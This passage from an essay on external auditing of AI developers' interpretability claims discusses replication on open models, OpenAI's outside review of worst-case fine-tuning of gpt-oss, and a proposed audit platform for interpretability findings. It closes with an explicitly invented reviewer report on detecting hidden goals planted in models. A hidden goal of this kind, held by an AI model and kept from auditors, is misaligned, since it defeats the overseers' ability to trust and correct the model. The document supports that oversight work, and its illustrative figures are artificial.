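The forum suggests that open-source models may help assessors replicate tests, but it also says that replication may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, which are often difficult to get. By that standard, running a developer's method on Llama is closer to a methodology review with added experiments, and doesn't count as replicating the developer's result on a closed model. The experiments can reveal errors that appear only when somebody runs the test, which the forum acknowledges a review on paper would miss. But they can't catch a mistake that the developer made only when running the method on its own model.

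Holistic review fills a gap that no experiment on an open model can. The forum tells reviewers to look for several errors, and one is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. This is the main danger when a developer reports that its tools found nothing.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of methodology review. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate whether a malicious user could give it serious biological or cyber capabilities. OpenAI judged that few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so it asked external reviewers to assess the method and results instead. Over several weeks, it showed them evaluation output and details of the fine-tuning. It changed the final procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected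 others.

This is a good precedent for interpretability claims. Its one important drawback is that OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. The contract terms OpenAI released treat the output of non-public models as confidential, but exempt information that an assessor already rightfully held without restriction. A reviewer would therefore be better off finishing and publishing the tests on open models before signing anything.

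### A proposal to audit interpretability findings

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for a system to audit interpretability research, so that people who depend on a finding can tell whether to trust it. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

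One proposal is an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into papers. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would track which assumptions each claim depends on, so that a claim loses support when one of its assumptions fails. Its ten-step example audit includes collecting the code and the exact model version, repeating part of the original experiment, and trying other measures, prompts and random seeds. If a tool has never been checked against a known answer, the proposal recommends testing it first on small models whose internal mechanism researchers built themselves. InterpBench, an existing collection, has 86 such models.

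This position paper proposes a system that doesn't exist yet, so no auditor can use it to certify a finding. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users and that they haven't worked out who would govern the guidelines or how to check frontier models. They also warn that a study that passes one audit may have faults the audit didn't test for.

For closed models, the problem arises near the start of the audit, when the auditor collects the model version, code and random seeds. An outsider can collect these for a study of Gemma but not for a developer's study of its own closed model. The system could therefore certify a reviewer's stand-in test, but not the finding about the deployed model unless the developer gave auditors access.

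### How a reviewer might report the result

For the invented developer, and with invented results, a reviewer's conclusion could read as follows:

> The developer states that an NLA found no hidden goal in its deployed model. The reviewers tested whether NLAs can find hidden goals in five open-weight models from four families, using 20 versions of each model with a planted goal and 10 without. They published the pass criterion in advance. Investigators with an NLA found 70 of the 100 goals, compared with 41 for investigators who had only transcripts, and reported a goal in 3 of the 50 controls. The method passed on four models and failed on the fifth, where investigators using it found 9 of 20 goals. The developer also ran its own NLA on the deployed model with 50 prompts written by the reviewers, who matched 38 of the descriptions to the right prompt. These results show that NLAs can find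 some hidden goals in open models and that the developer's NLA can recover some content from the deployed model, but not how often that NLA would find a hidden goal there. The reviewers did not examine the transcripts behind the developer's statement and have not shown that the deployed model has no hidden goal.
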